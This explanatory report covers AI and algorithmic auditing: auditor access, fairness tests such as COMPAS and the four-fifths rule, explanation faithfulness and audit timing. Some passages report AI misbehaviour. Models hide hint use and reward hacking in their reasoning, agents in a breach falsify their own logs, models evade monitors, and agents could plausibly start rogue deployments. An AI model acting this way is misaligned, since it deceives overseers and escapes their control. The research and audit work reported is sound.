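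The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so looking inside the model adds little. Data matters because small samples give imprecise estimates of the gap. If about half of each group passes, comparing 50 people from each group gives a standard error of about ten percentage points for the difference in pass rates, and halving that error takes four times as many people. The value of computing power is less certain. With 100 queries, the smallest probes had so many inputs that each layer shrank to a single neuron, so some of the gain from larger probes probably comes from the experiment's design.

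Substituted answers could not be detected from the answers alone. The AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries the probe had, because a yes or no doesn't show which input produced it. Access to the score behind the answer helped, as did access to the internal layers nearest the input and nearest the output. In a variant of the experiment, the developer picked the closest input with the opposite answer, without matching the confidence. Those inputs tended to be borderline cases with unusually low confidence, so the score alone was enough for near-perfect detection. The access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on how carefully the developer chooses the substitutes.

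For detecting lies, access to one internal layer helped more on average than having 30 times as much data. Probes that used the layer reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts, while probes that used only the text and word probabilities reached 0.90 with 3,000. Probes with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts reached 0.98.

The averages hide large differences between models. On Qwen, the largest probes scored 0.98 with one layer and 100 transcripts, but only 0.88 with 3,000 transcripts and no layers. On Mistral, they did better with the extra transcripts (0.88) than with the layer (0.85). A regulator who had tested only Mistral might conclude that data can replace access, and then ask for too little access to Qwen.

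The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. This is a serious problem for auditors, who can't know in advance what kind of lie a model will tell. In one of the new tests, the user asked a multiple-choice question and stated a harmful purpose. The model counted as lying if it chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. On these lies, the Llama and Mistral probes did no better than guessing. For probes that could read internal layers, adding training transcripts slightly lowered the average score on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive.

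### From simulated audits to commercial ones

The order of importance is more likely than the exact figures to apply to other models. A fairness gap is measured from outputs, whatever the model's size, and a single yes-or-no output can't show which input produced it. But a program that reads CVs takes in far more than five numbers. Goyal and colleagues also trained the probes for the first two tasks on more than 1,000 classifiers of the same design, for which they already knew the right answers. A commercial auditor may have only one unfamiliar model and no known answers to train a probe on. Goyal and colleagues intend their method for researchers in controlled conditions, and note that a better probe might do more with the same resources.

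Auditors can't always get more data by sending more queries. New York City's rules for hiring tools generally require them to use records of real applicants, and don't let them infer a missing race or sex. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that an employer can have many records but too few usable ones, because it never asked applicants for these details. Access to the model's weights would not supply them.

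The experiments also measure only a small part of an audit's computing costs. The largest probe had just 200,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Much of the cost of auditing a leading model can come from running large models. For the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR accepted roughly $400,000 of free model use. The finding that a larger probe adds little to lie detection therefore doesn't mean that such an audit would be cheap.

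Still, the results are useful when negotiating access. An auditor checking for a fairness gap could reasonably accept more queries in place of internal access, but should refuse that substitute when checking whether the company is substituting answers. For the kind of lie detection tested here, a company might offer access to the layer nearest the output and keep the rest private. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which goes further without handing over the weights. The company runs the auditor's white-box tests on its own servers and returns the results. Building a system for this that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem.

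The experiments did not cover training data, internal documents, staff interviews or the length of the audit. Audits of whole companies depend heavily on these, and nobody has yet measured how far they can replace access to the model.

### What outside evaluators have received

Evaluators of leading models have often had less access than the probes in these experiments used. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that companies often restricted evaluators to black-box access, gave them limited information that they often could not verify, and allowed them days rather than weeks to do their work.

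Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. If access lasts longer, the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a different version from the one tested.

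OpenAI gave METR more time with GPT-5 in 2025. Access began four weeks before release, which is about the 20 business days in the EU code. The extra time let METR examine some dangers more deeply, but METR did not assess whether the model's goals matched OpenAI's intentions, or the risks of misuse and persuasion.

Companies have also begun to share internal evidence. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI gave METR information about OpenAI's test results, and METR called this the start of a prototype for oversight based on checking a developer's findings. In another evaluation, OpenAI confirmed only that METR's findings did not contradict its own. Charnock and colleagues class such yes-or-no statements as the minimum level of disclosure about internal tests. These statements help an evaluator notice a conflict, but the evaluator still has to trust that they are true.

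The widest access came in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence about how well each company could control its AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company could then approve which non-public evidence METR used publicly. METR considered its access and editorial independence greater than in earlier evaluations.

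With this access, METR could assess the companies as well as their models. It judged that internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they operate outside the company's control, but could not make these deployments very hard for the company to stop. Tests of the public products alone could not have supported that judgement, because it also depends on each company's internal security and monitoring.

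Evaluators have had to build their own safeguards to receive such material. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes giving each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda", and keeping the code for each evaluation in a separate copy that only the people working on that evaluation can open. Staff use the codenames even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean.

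Charnock and colleagues propose matching access to the risk of each release. Black-box access and basic information might be enough for a minor update. A large jump in abilities would call for grey-box access and substantial information, such as the methods behind the company's own tests. White-box access and comprehensive information would suit a fundamental advance or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. These access levels are separate from the AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusion.

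The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit this scale either. The investigators had unusually good evidence of what the agents had done, but they couldn't query the main model, and Cen and Alur consider such queries the minimum level of access.

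## What can an audit of fairness or explainability alone show?

An auditor with enough access still has to decide which property of the system to test. Many audits test only one, usually fairness, and the law often requires no more. Such an audit can answer a well-defined question, but the system may still fail badly on a property that nobody tested.

According to Raji and colleagues, the US government's standards institute regularly tested vendors' facial recognition products but for years did not measure differences between demographic groups. It therefore missed that the products were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The Gender Shades study, which examined such differences, prompted the institute to start measuring them. Testing fairness alone, however, can miss that a system does its job badly. For example, a hiring program that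 picks applicants at random treats every group equally but is useless to the employer.

### The four-fifths rule

An audit of hiring software usually starts with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the program passes. The impact ratio compares one group's rate with that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

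If a program passes 40 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the impact ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80. The best-known threshold for this ratio is also 0.80. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the procedure disproportionately excludes a group (EEOC, 2024). The program in the example passes because its ratio is exactly four-fifths. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how the existing requirements may apply to AI selection tools, and New York City's Local Law 144 also uses the impact ratio.

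The ratio alone doesn't tell a reader how many applicants there were. The table shows the same result with two sample sizes.

| Applicants in each group | Women and men selected | Impact ratio | Chance of a gap this large if the program treats both groups alike | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 and 50 | 0.80 | About 16% | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 400 and 500 | 0.80 | Less than 0.001% | 0.73 to 0.88 |

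With 100 men and 100 women, the difference is within ordinary sampling error, so the program may favour men heavily or women slightly. If one fewer woman had succeeded, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the program would have failed. With 1,000 of each, the difference is statistically significant, so chance is a very poor explanation, yet the program still passes.

Under the EEOC guidelines, a gap in selection rates that passes the four-fifths test can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a gap that fails may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. An auditor who reports only whether a system passed the four-fifths test has therefore applied only part of the guidelines.

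The ratio can also miss large differences in rejection rates when most people pass. If a program accepts 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.92, although the program rejects women five times as often as men.

The result also depends on how applicants are grouped. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the program selects 30 Black women, 50 Black men, 50 white women and 50 white men. It has selected 40 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.80. It has also selected 40 per cent of Black applicants and 50 per cent of white applicants, so it passes on both sex and race. But the ratio for Black women compared with any of the other three groups is 0.60. The guidelines ask employers to keep records by sex and by race or ethnic group, and an auditor who calculates those two sets of ratios separately would miss this disparity.

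Hiring usually has several stages, and an audit's result can also depend on which stage it covers. Suppose a program passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women to interview, a ratio of 0.67, and the interviewers then hire 20 men and 18 women. The ratio for the whole process is 0.90. Under the guidelines' "bottom line" policy, federal agencies would not usually examine the program separately. But the policy guides only the agencies' enforcement, and in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) the Supreme Court held that a good overall result does not protect an employer from a lawsuit over one discriminatory stage.

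A good impact ratio does not show that the program can identify good workers. Under the guidelines, adverse impact raises the question of whether the test is valid, meaning that it predicts job performance or measures something important to the job. An employer whose process has no adverse impact does not have to answer that question. The guidelines thus used the ratio as a first step, and an audit that stops there may approve a program that nobody has shown to work.

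### Why both sides could be right about COMPAS

An auditor who examines only fairness still has to choose between definitions of it. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending, shows how much depends on that choice.

ProPublica's journalists used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, for *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). They kept only the people scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk. The journalists treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

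The journalists published the number of people in each category, from which anyone can calculate the main measures:

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate: share of those who did not reoffend but had a higher-risk rating | 45% | 23% |
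| Miss rate: share of those who reoffended but had a low-risk rating | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasised the last two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black defendants who did to have a lower-risk rating from COMPAS.

Northpointe, the developer, replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, 2016). Its researchers argued that bias should be judged by comparing people with the same rating. A higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for Black and white defendants, so they concluded that the scores were not biased.

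In its rejoinder, ProPublica contrasted the views of the judges who use the scores and the defendants who receive them. A judge wants to know how likely a person rated higher-risk is to reoffend, which is the question Northpointe had answered. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being rated higher-risk anyway, which is the question ProPublica had answered.

A little algebra shows why the answers conflict. Let p be the base rate, and FNR the miss rate (short for "false negative rate"). In a group of N people:

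1. The number who reoffend is p × N.
2. The program correctly flags (1 − FNR) × p × N of them.
3. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false alarms for each correct flag.
4. Multiplying the results of steps 2 and 3 gives the number of false alarms. Dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

The result is:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

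Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If two groups have the same PPV and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 for each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The program correctly flags 350 of them and wrongly flags 150 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 30 per cent. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The program correctly flags 210 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 700, a rate of about 13 per cent. The program is equally reliable for both groups by the judge's measure, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged if they are in the first group.

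The developer could bring the first group's false positive rate down to 13 per cent without changing the PPV, but only if the program missed 70 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 30 per cent. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). No risk score can satisfy several common definitions of fairness at once, except in special cases such as equal base rates or perfect prediction.

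The formula also shows roughly how much of the COMPAS gap comes from base rates. If COMPAS had the same PPV and miss rate for each group as it had for all defendants together, the false positive rates would be about 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants, a gap of 16 percentage points compared with the 21 that ProPublica found. Most of the disparity would therefore remain even if COMPAS were equally reliable for both groups in Northpointe's sense.

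This doesn't make the disparity harmless, because the base rates are open to question. They are based on arrests, and if police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the data will exaggerate the difference in reoffending. Neither side's measure can show whether this is happening. On a third measure, which counts a low-risk rating as being selected, the impact ratio for Black defendants is 0.63, well below the four-fifths threshold.

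ProPublica's data also contained too many reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traced the error to the cutoff date for inclusion, which ProPublica had applied properly to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. Correcting the cutoff lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. It also changes the PPV, on which Northpointe's defence rests, but has little effect on the false positive and miss rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Outsiders could discover the mistake because ProPublica had published its data.

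An audit confined to race would also have missed much of what ProPublica reported. Of the women COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5 per cent reoffended, compared with 61.2 per cent of the men with the same rating, so a judge who read the labels literally would overestimate the danger from women. Northpointe sold a version designed for women, but Broward County did not use it. COMPAS was also not especially accurate. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked them correctly about 64 per cent of the time, below the 70 per cent that Northpointe's rule of thumb set as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy.

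An auditor can't say whether a system is fair until someone has chosen a measure of fairness. That choice depends on which mistakes matter most, which is a legal and moral question. When a score can help keep someone in jail before trial, a false positive may keep an innocent person there. That is a good reason to report false positive rates even if the developer prefers another measure.

### The Pymetrics and HireVue audits

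Companies that hire their own auditors can choose which question about fairness the auditors examine. Two audits of hiring software, both made public in 2021, differ in how much outsiders could learn about that choice.

Pymetrics sold short computer games that measured traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each job, it trained a model on the game results of the client's successful employees and scored applicants by how similar their results were. Before using a model, the company checked it against the four-fifths rule. It paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to audit this process, and they reported the results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021).

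The researchers asked whether Pymetrics's code carried out the fairness check correctly, whether the models used race or sex directly, and whether an employee could get around the check by accident or on purpose. The company largely passed. The researchers did not test whether the games identified people who would do the job well. Manish Raghavan, who studies hiring algorithms, told MIT Technology Review that the audit seemed to check whether Pymetrics was doing what it said, not whether it was doing the right thing.

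That describes the scope accurately, and a limited audit is still useful. Clients that had relied on Pymetrics's promise to check every model now had evidence from outside the company that the check worked. But the paper's title calls the algorithms "fair" without qualification, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics. Readers learn only from the text that "fair" means meeting a rule that allows a 20 per cent shortfall in selection rates.

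HireVue's software assesses recorded job interviews. ORCAA, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consultancy, audited one use of it, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. In January 2021 HireVue announced the result along with its decision to drop facial analysis from its assessments. It quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

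Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and wrote in Fast Company that it did not support a claim about all of HireVue's assessments. The audit had not examined the facial analysis that critics had attacked, or HireVue's predictions of employees' performance. ORCAA itself had suggested more work on how applicants' accents affect their scores.

Raji and colleagues note that critics have accused HireVue, Twitter and Facebook of focusing narrowly on fairness, which drew attention away from problems that are harder to measure. In HireVue's case, the neglected problem was product validity, meaning whether someone's recorded answers predict how well they will work. That question is more basic than whether the scores are similar across groups, and a customer might reasonably expect an audit to begin with it.

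A company can advertise this way without hiring an auditor. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method devised by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. Even if the claim were true, it would not address the legal actions in California, Illinois and the European Union over how Clearview had collected images of people's faces.

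### Three questions about explanations

Explainability is harder to audit than fairness because the word covers several things. Suppose a bank's program rejects a loan application, and the bank tells the applicant that her credit history is too short. An auditor can check whether the bank gave her an explanation, whether the length of her credit history caused the rejection, and whether she can do anything with the information. The bank might do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

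In the first check, which is mostly clerical, the auditor samples decisions and looks for the notice that should accompany each one. Some laws require such notices, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 on how much a company must explain when trade secrets are involved. A complete set of notices shows that the bank follows a procedure, but the reasons given in them could all still be wrong.

Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how well an explanation matches what the model did. A common way to explain a scoring program's result is feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to it. But different attribution methods can attribute the same decision to different causes. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84 per cent had met such disagreements in their work. There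 was no agreed way to resolve them. An auditor who accepts the first plausible explanation may therefore be relying on the developer's choice of method.

Some explanations barely depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its answer. They replaced the model's trained weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. The highlighted areas should then have changed completely, but several methods still produced much the same picture. Those areas looked convincing mainly because they followed the edges of objects in the image.

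Language models raise the problem in a new form because they can explain their own answers. Many also write out their reasoning before they answer, but an auditor can't assume that this text records how the model decided. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

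Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. When the hint was presented as information obtained without authorisation, Claude mentioned it in 41 per cent of cases and R1 in 19 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned a high score. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

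*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides a closer test for hiring audits. The researchers asked several language models to decide which job applicants to interview, and changed the names on the CVs to suggest a different race or sex. In a simple set-up, instructions not to discriminate removed the bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. An auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the bias, but could have found it by swapping the names and comparing the decisions.

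Unfaithful reasoning also appears without hints or altered names, though much less often. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place is further south than another and then the reverse. A model that answers "yes" to both has contradicted itself, and some models did this consistently while giving a different justification each time. The researchers found such patterns in 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The low figure is compatible with the 25 per cent from the hint experiment because it measures how often a model rationalises ordinary factual answers, not how often it admits an influence that the researchers know is present.

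Other evidence supports reading a model's written reasoning. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that the hint experiments mostly use tasks a model can do without writing anything down. When a task is too hard for the model to do without writing, the text is part of the computation, and the model finds it harder to hide what it is doing. In their tests, models concealed their intentions from a monitor only with considerable help.

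This suggests that written reasoning is more useful for investigating a long, complicated task, such as a cyberattack, than for checking a quick judgement about a CV. A hiring decision requires little written reasoning, so a preference can affect it without appearing in the text. All these experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the percentages still apply, but the tests are easy to repeat on a current model.

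Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who receives it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw how it calculated the price. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting what it would do. But they were no better at deciding when to follow it and worse at noticing its serious mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

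Unlike the people in that study, the rejected loan applicant needs to correct an error, challenge the decision or improve her chances next time. An auditor can test whether notices help with this by giving real ones to people like her and asking what they would do next. If most of them can't say, the notice has failed, even if it is accurate. This test costs more than counting notices, and an audit of "explainability" may well leave it out.

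The answer to all three questions can also be yes for an unfair system. A bank could tell an applicant, accurately and clearly, that it rejected her because of her postcode. She would understand the decision, but only a comparison with other applicants would show whether the bank's use of postcodes excluded one ethnic group.

### Checks that make a narrow audit harder to fool

A company that knows it faces only a narrow test can make a system look compliant when it isn't. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues showed that an auditor may not detect this from yes-or-no answers alone.

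One of the most useful checks is for the auditor to resubmit a sample of real past applications and compare the system's decisions with those on record. Some differences will have innocent causes, such as a software update or a manager who overruled the system, but the company should be able to explain them. If possible, the records should come from the employer or public body that uses the system, because the developer has less control over them.

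ProPublica's investigation used real records from the start. Northpointe did not choose the cases, and the scores had reached a court. But real records also have faults. Some names and birth dates were wrong, and when the journalists checked 400 cases, they found that 3.75 per cent had been matched to the wrong criminal record or contained another error.

Auditors can also fix the measures, groups and thresholds in writing before they see any results. Without this, someone could easily pick a favourable measure afterwards, as the COMPAS figures show. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating when it counted scores of 5 to 10 as a prediction of reoffending, and three times as likely when it counted only scores of 8 to 10. A report that gives the number of people in every category lets readers try other thresholds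 and measures.

The most direct way to check an explanation is to change the stated reason and see whether the decision changes. If the bank blames a rejection on a short credit history, the auditor can submit the same application with a longer one. A second rejection doesn't prove that the explanation was false, since the application may have had other weaknesses, but a pattern of such rejections would be hard to defend. The auditor can also change a detail that the explanation never mentions, as Karvonen and Marks did with applicants' names.

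### The case for testing one thing

Single-property audits have the usual advantages of a narrow scope. The impact ratio is an extreme case, since an employer with decent records can calculate it in a spreadsheet. Proving that a hiring test is valid takes far more work. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department legal opinion, the federal guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of validity study alone. If every audit had to cover validity, security, privacy and explanations as well as fairness, many small employers would probably have no audit at all.

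A narrow audit can also be decisive when the system fails it. ProPublica didn't have to examine Northpointe's security or management to show that false alarms were more common for Black defendants. A pass is much weaker evidence, since it covers only the chosen quality, definition and groups. Single-property audits are therefore better for exposing a fault than for recommending a product, which is what HireVue used its audit to do.

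The remaining argument is that a fairness test is tied to a legal duty, unlike a vague promise to be "responsible". That duty is now in dispute in the United States. Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, covers practices that disproportionately harm one group ("disparate impact"), even without proof of intent to discriminate. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule are unconstitutional because they create liability from unequal effects alone.

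The opinion's main argument is that employers who fear a bad ratio will make decisions by race to improve it. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on the fire department's promotion exam. The city faced a possible lawsuit if it used the results, and a lawsuit from the successful candidates if it threw them out. The opinion would treat aptitude tests and similar requirements as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. It would still allow statistics as one piece of evidence that an employer discriminated on purpose.

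The concern about incentives is serious for auditors, since a vendor could raise its impact ratio by adjusting scores according to race. But the ratio doesn't require this, and an employer can respond to a low one by checking whether the test is valid or looking for an equally effective test that excludes fewer people. Congress also wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so the theory doesn't depend on the guidelines. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that employers can still face liability because the opinion lacks the force of law. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) cautions that the opinion doesn't free employers to stop monitoring selection tools.

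Federal agencies have nevertheless begun to act on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the federal government, issued an interim rule removing the guidelines from its regulations but kept the requirement that hiring practices be related to the job. The EEOC planned to rescind its own interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, though the National Law Review noted that it had not yet issued a final rule. After rescission, auditors could still calculate impact ratios and cities could still require them, but a ratio below 0.80 would carry less weight with the federal agency that enforces the law.

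## When do audits happen relative to harm?

The timing of an audit changes how much harm it can still prevent and how much the auditor can learn from real cases, even when the method is the same. For example, an auditor calculates an impact ratio the same way before a hiring program goes on sale as after a rejected applicant has sued.

### From design to incident

Suppose a public agency wants a program that selects benefit claims for fraud checks. An auditor could examine it at five stages:

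- Design: the auditor asks what information the program will use. If the plan includes the claimant's nationality, the agency can drop it at almost no cost.
- Training: the auditor checks the past cases the program learns from. If investigators used to concentrate on one neighbourhood, the program may learn to do the same.
- Before release: the auditor runs the finished program on old claims and compares the results for different groups.
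- In use: the auditor studies real claims and how officials respond to the program's scores.
- After an incident: the auditor starts with a wrongly accused family and works back to the cause.

An ex ante audit finishes before the system goes into use, while an ex post audit follows reported or suspected harm. A proactive audit begins before anyone has reported harm, but the system may already be in use. For example, the yearly audits of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act can be proactive, even though the platforms have been running for years.

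People can't complain about harm they don't know about. A claimant rarely learns that a program selected her file, so three years without complaints are weak evidence that the program is fair.

*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme that covers most of this timeline. The scheme is for highly automated systems, such as vehicles, medical devices and trading software, whose failures can have serious consequences. It has three parts: risk assessments, audit trails and adherence to local rules.

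The assessment comes before the system goes into use. The developer lists what could go wrong and for whom, ranks the risks by probability and severity, and documents how it has reduced them. If the system continues to learn, someone has to keep checking whether the original assumptions still hold.

The audit trail works like an aircraft's flight recorder. A medical device, for instance, would store the time of every keypress along with its sensor readings, so that investigators could reconstruct an accident or a near miss. The adherence check determines whether the system meets the rules of its location and industry. A care robot might have to follow a city's privacy rules as well as health regulations. Auditors would turn such rules into yes-or-no tests.

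The audit trail may be the most useful part, because an audit after the harm has little evidence to examine unless someone was already keeping records. In the Hugging Face breach, some AI agents falsified their own records, so the log has to be stored where the system can't reach it. The yes-or-no tests need agreed rules, and Falco and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet written minimum specifications, comparable to a building code, for highly automated systems.

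### Audits after release

Gender Shades is the best-known outside audit to be followed by improvements in the audited products. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, each labelled by sex and skin type.

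Buolamwini and Gebru ran the tests in 2017 and published *Gender Shades* in February 2018. In August 2018, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows each program's error rate.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
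| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

In 2017, no program misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. By the second test, all three companies in the original study had released new versions, and each had improved most for darker-skinned women. In that test, the two companies not included in the first audit had higher error rates for these women than any of the original three.

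This suggests, but doesn't prove, that public naming made a difference. Without 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can tell whether they were also improving. The second test used the same photographs as the first, so some of the gains may not carry over to other faces. IBM's program still misclassified about one in six of the darker-skinned women.

The study was closer to a proactive audit than an investigation of an incident, because no customer's complaint about these three products prompted it. It still took place after the products were released, and nobody knows how many people the earlier versions had misclassified.

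In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the harm was much more serious and the outside review took years. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to select benefit applications for manual checks. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and the officials who checked a high-scoring application got no explanation of the score. The authority often demanded that parents repay the whole benefit over a small mistake, which left some owing tens of thousands of euros. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents.

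In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's harsh treatment of 232 families, but its review covered officials' behaviour, not the model. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that the tax authority had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. That December a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021. Outside bodies therefore first reported on any of the families' cases about four years after the model was introduced, and on the use of nationality after about seven years.

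An audit of the model in 2013 could have found the nationality factor, and the authority could have removed it before the model scored anyone. But the model only selected files. The ruinous debts resulted from how officials handled those files and from a strict repayment policy, and an auditor who tested only the software would have missed both.

By 2020, investigators could see how officials had used the scores. They could examine files, letters and debts, and follow a family's case from start to finish. Such evidence also helps identify who is owed compensation. ProPublica also had outcomes to examine when it studied COMPAS, and could compare the scores with two years of later arrests.

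Compensation can repay the money, but it can't undo the years a family spent in debt. The evidence may also have deteriorated by the time an auditor arrives. For example, OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved in the Hugging Face breach before the outside investigation. An ex post audit only happens if someone notices the harm, so the faults that are hardest to see are the least likely to prompt one.

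### Tests before release

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published figures on how long outside evaluators get with leading AI models before release, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checking the results. The table gives examples from that list and adds two tests from September 2026.

| Model | Date | Outside evaluator | Time |
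|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
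| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

Every period in the table is shorter than the EU code's 20 working days. The figures may not be typical, because developers often don't publish the time they allowed.

Outside testers had more time with some earlier models. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch, and testers worked on GPT-4o for about ten weeks before release. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. The comparison is rough because the earlier testers were mostly red-teaming rather than running a fixed set of evaluations.

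There is little public evidence that these tests change releases. The clearest case is from May 2025, when Apollo Research, a safety organisation, advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic released a later version. The advice may have influenced the work in between, but the company was still developing the model anyway.

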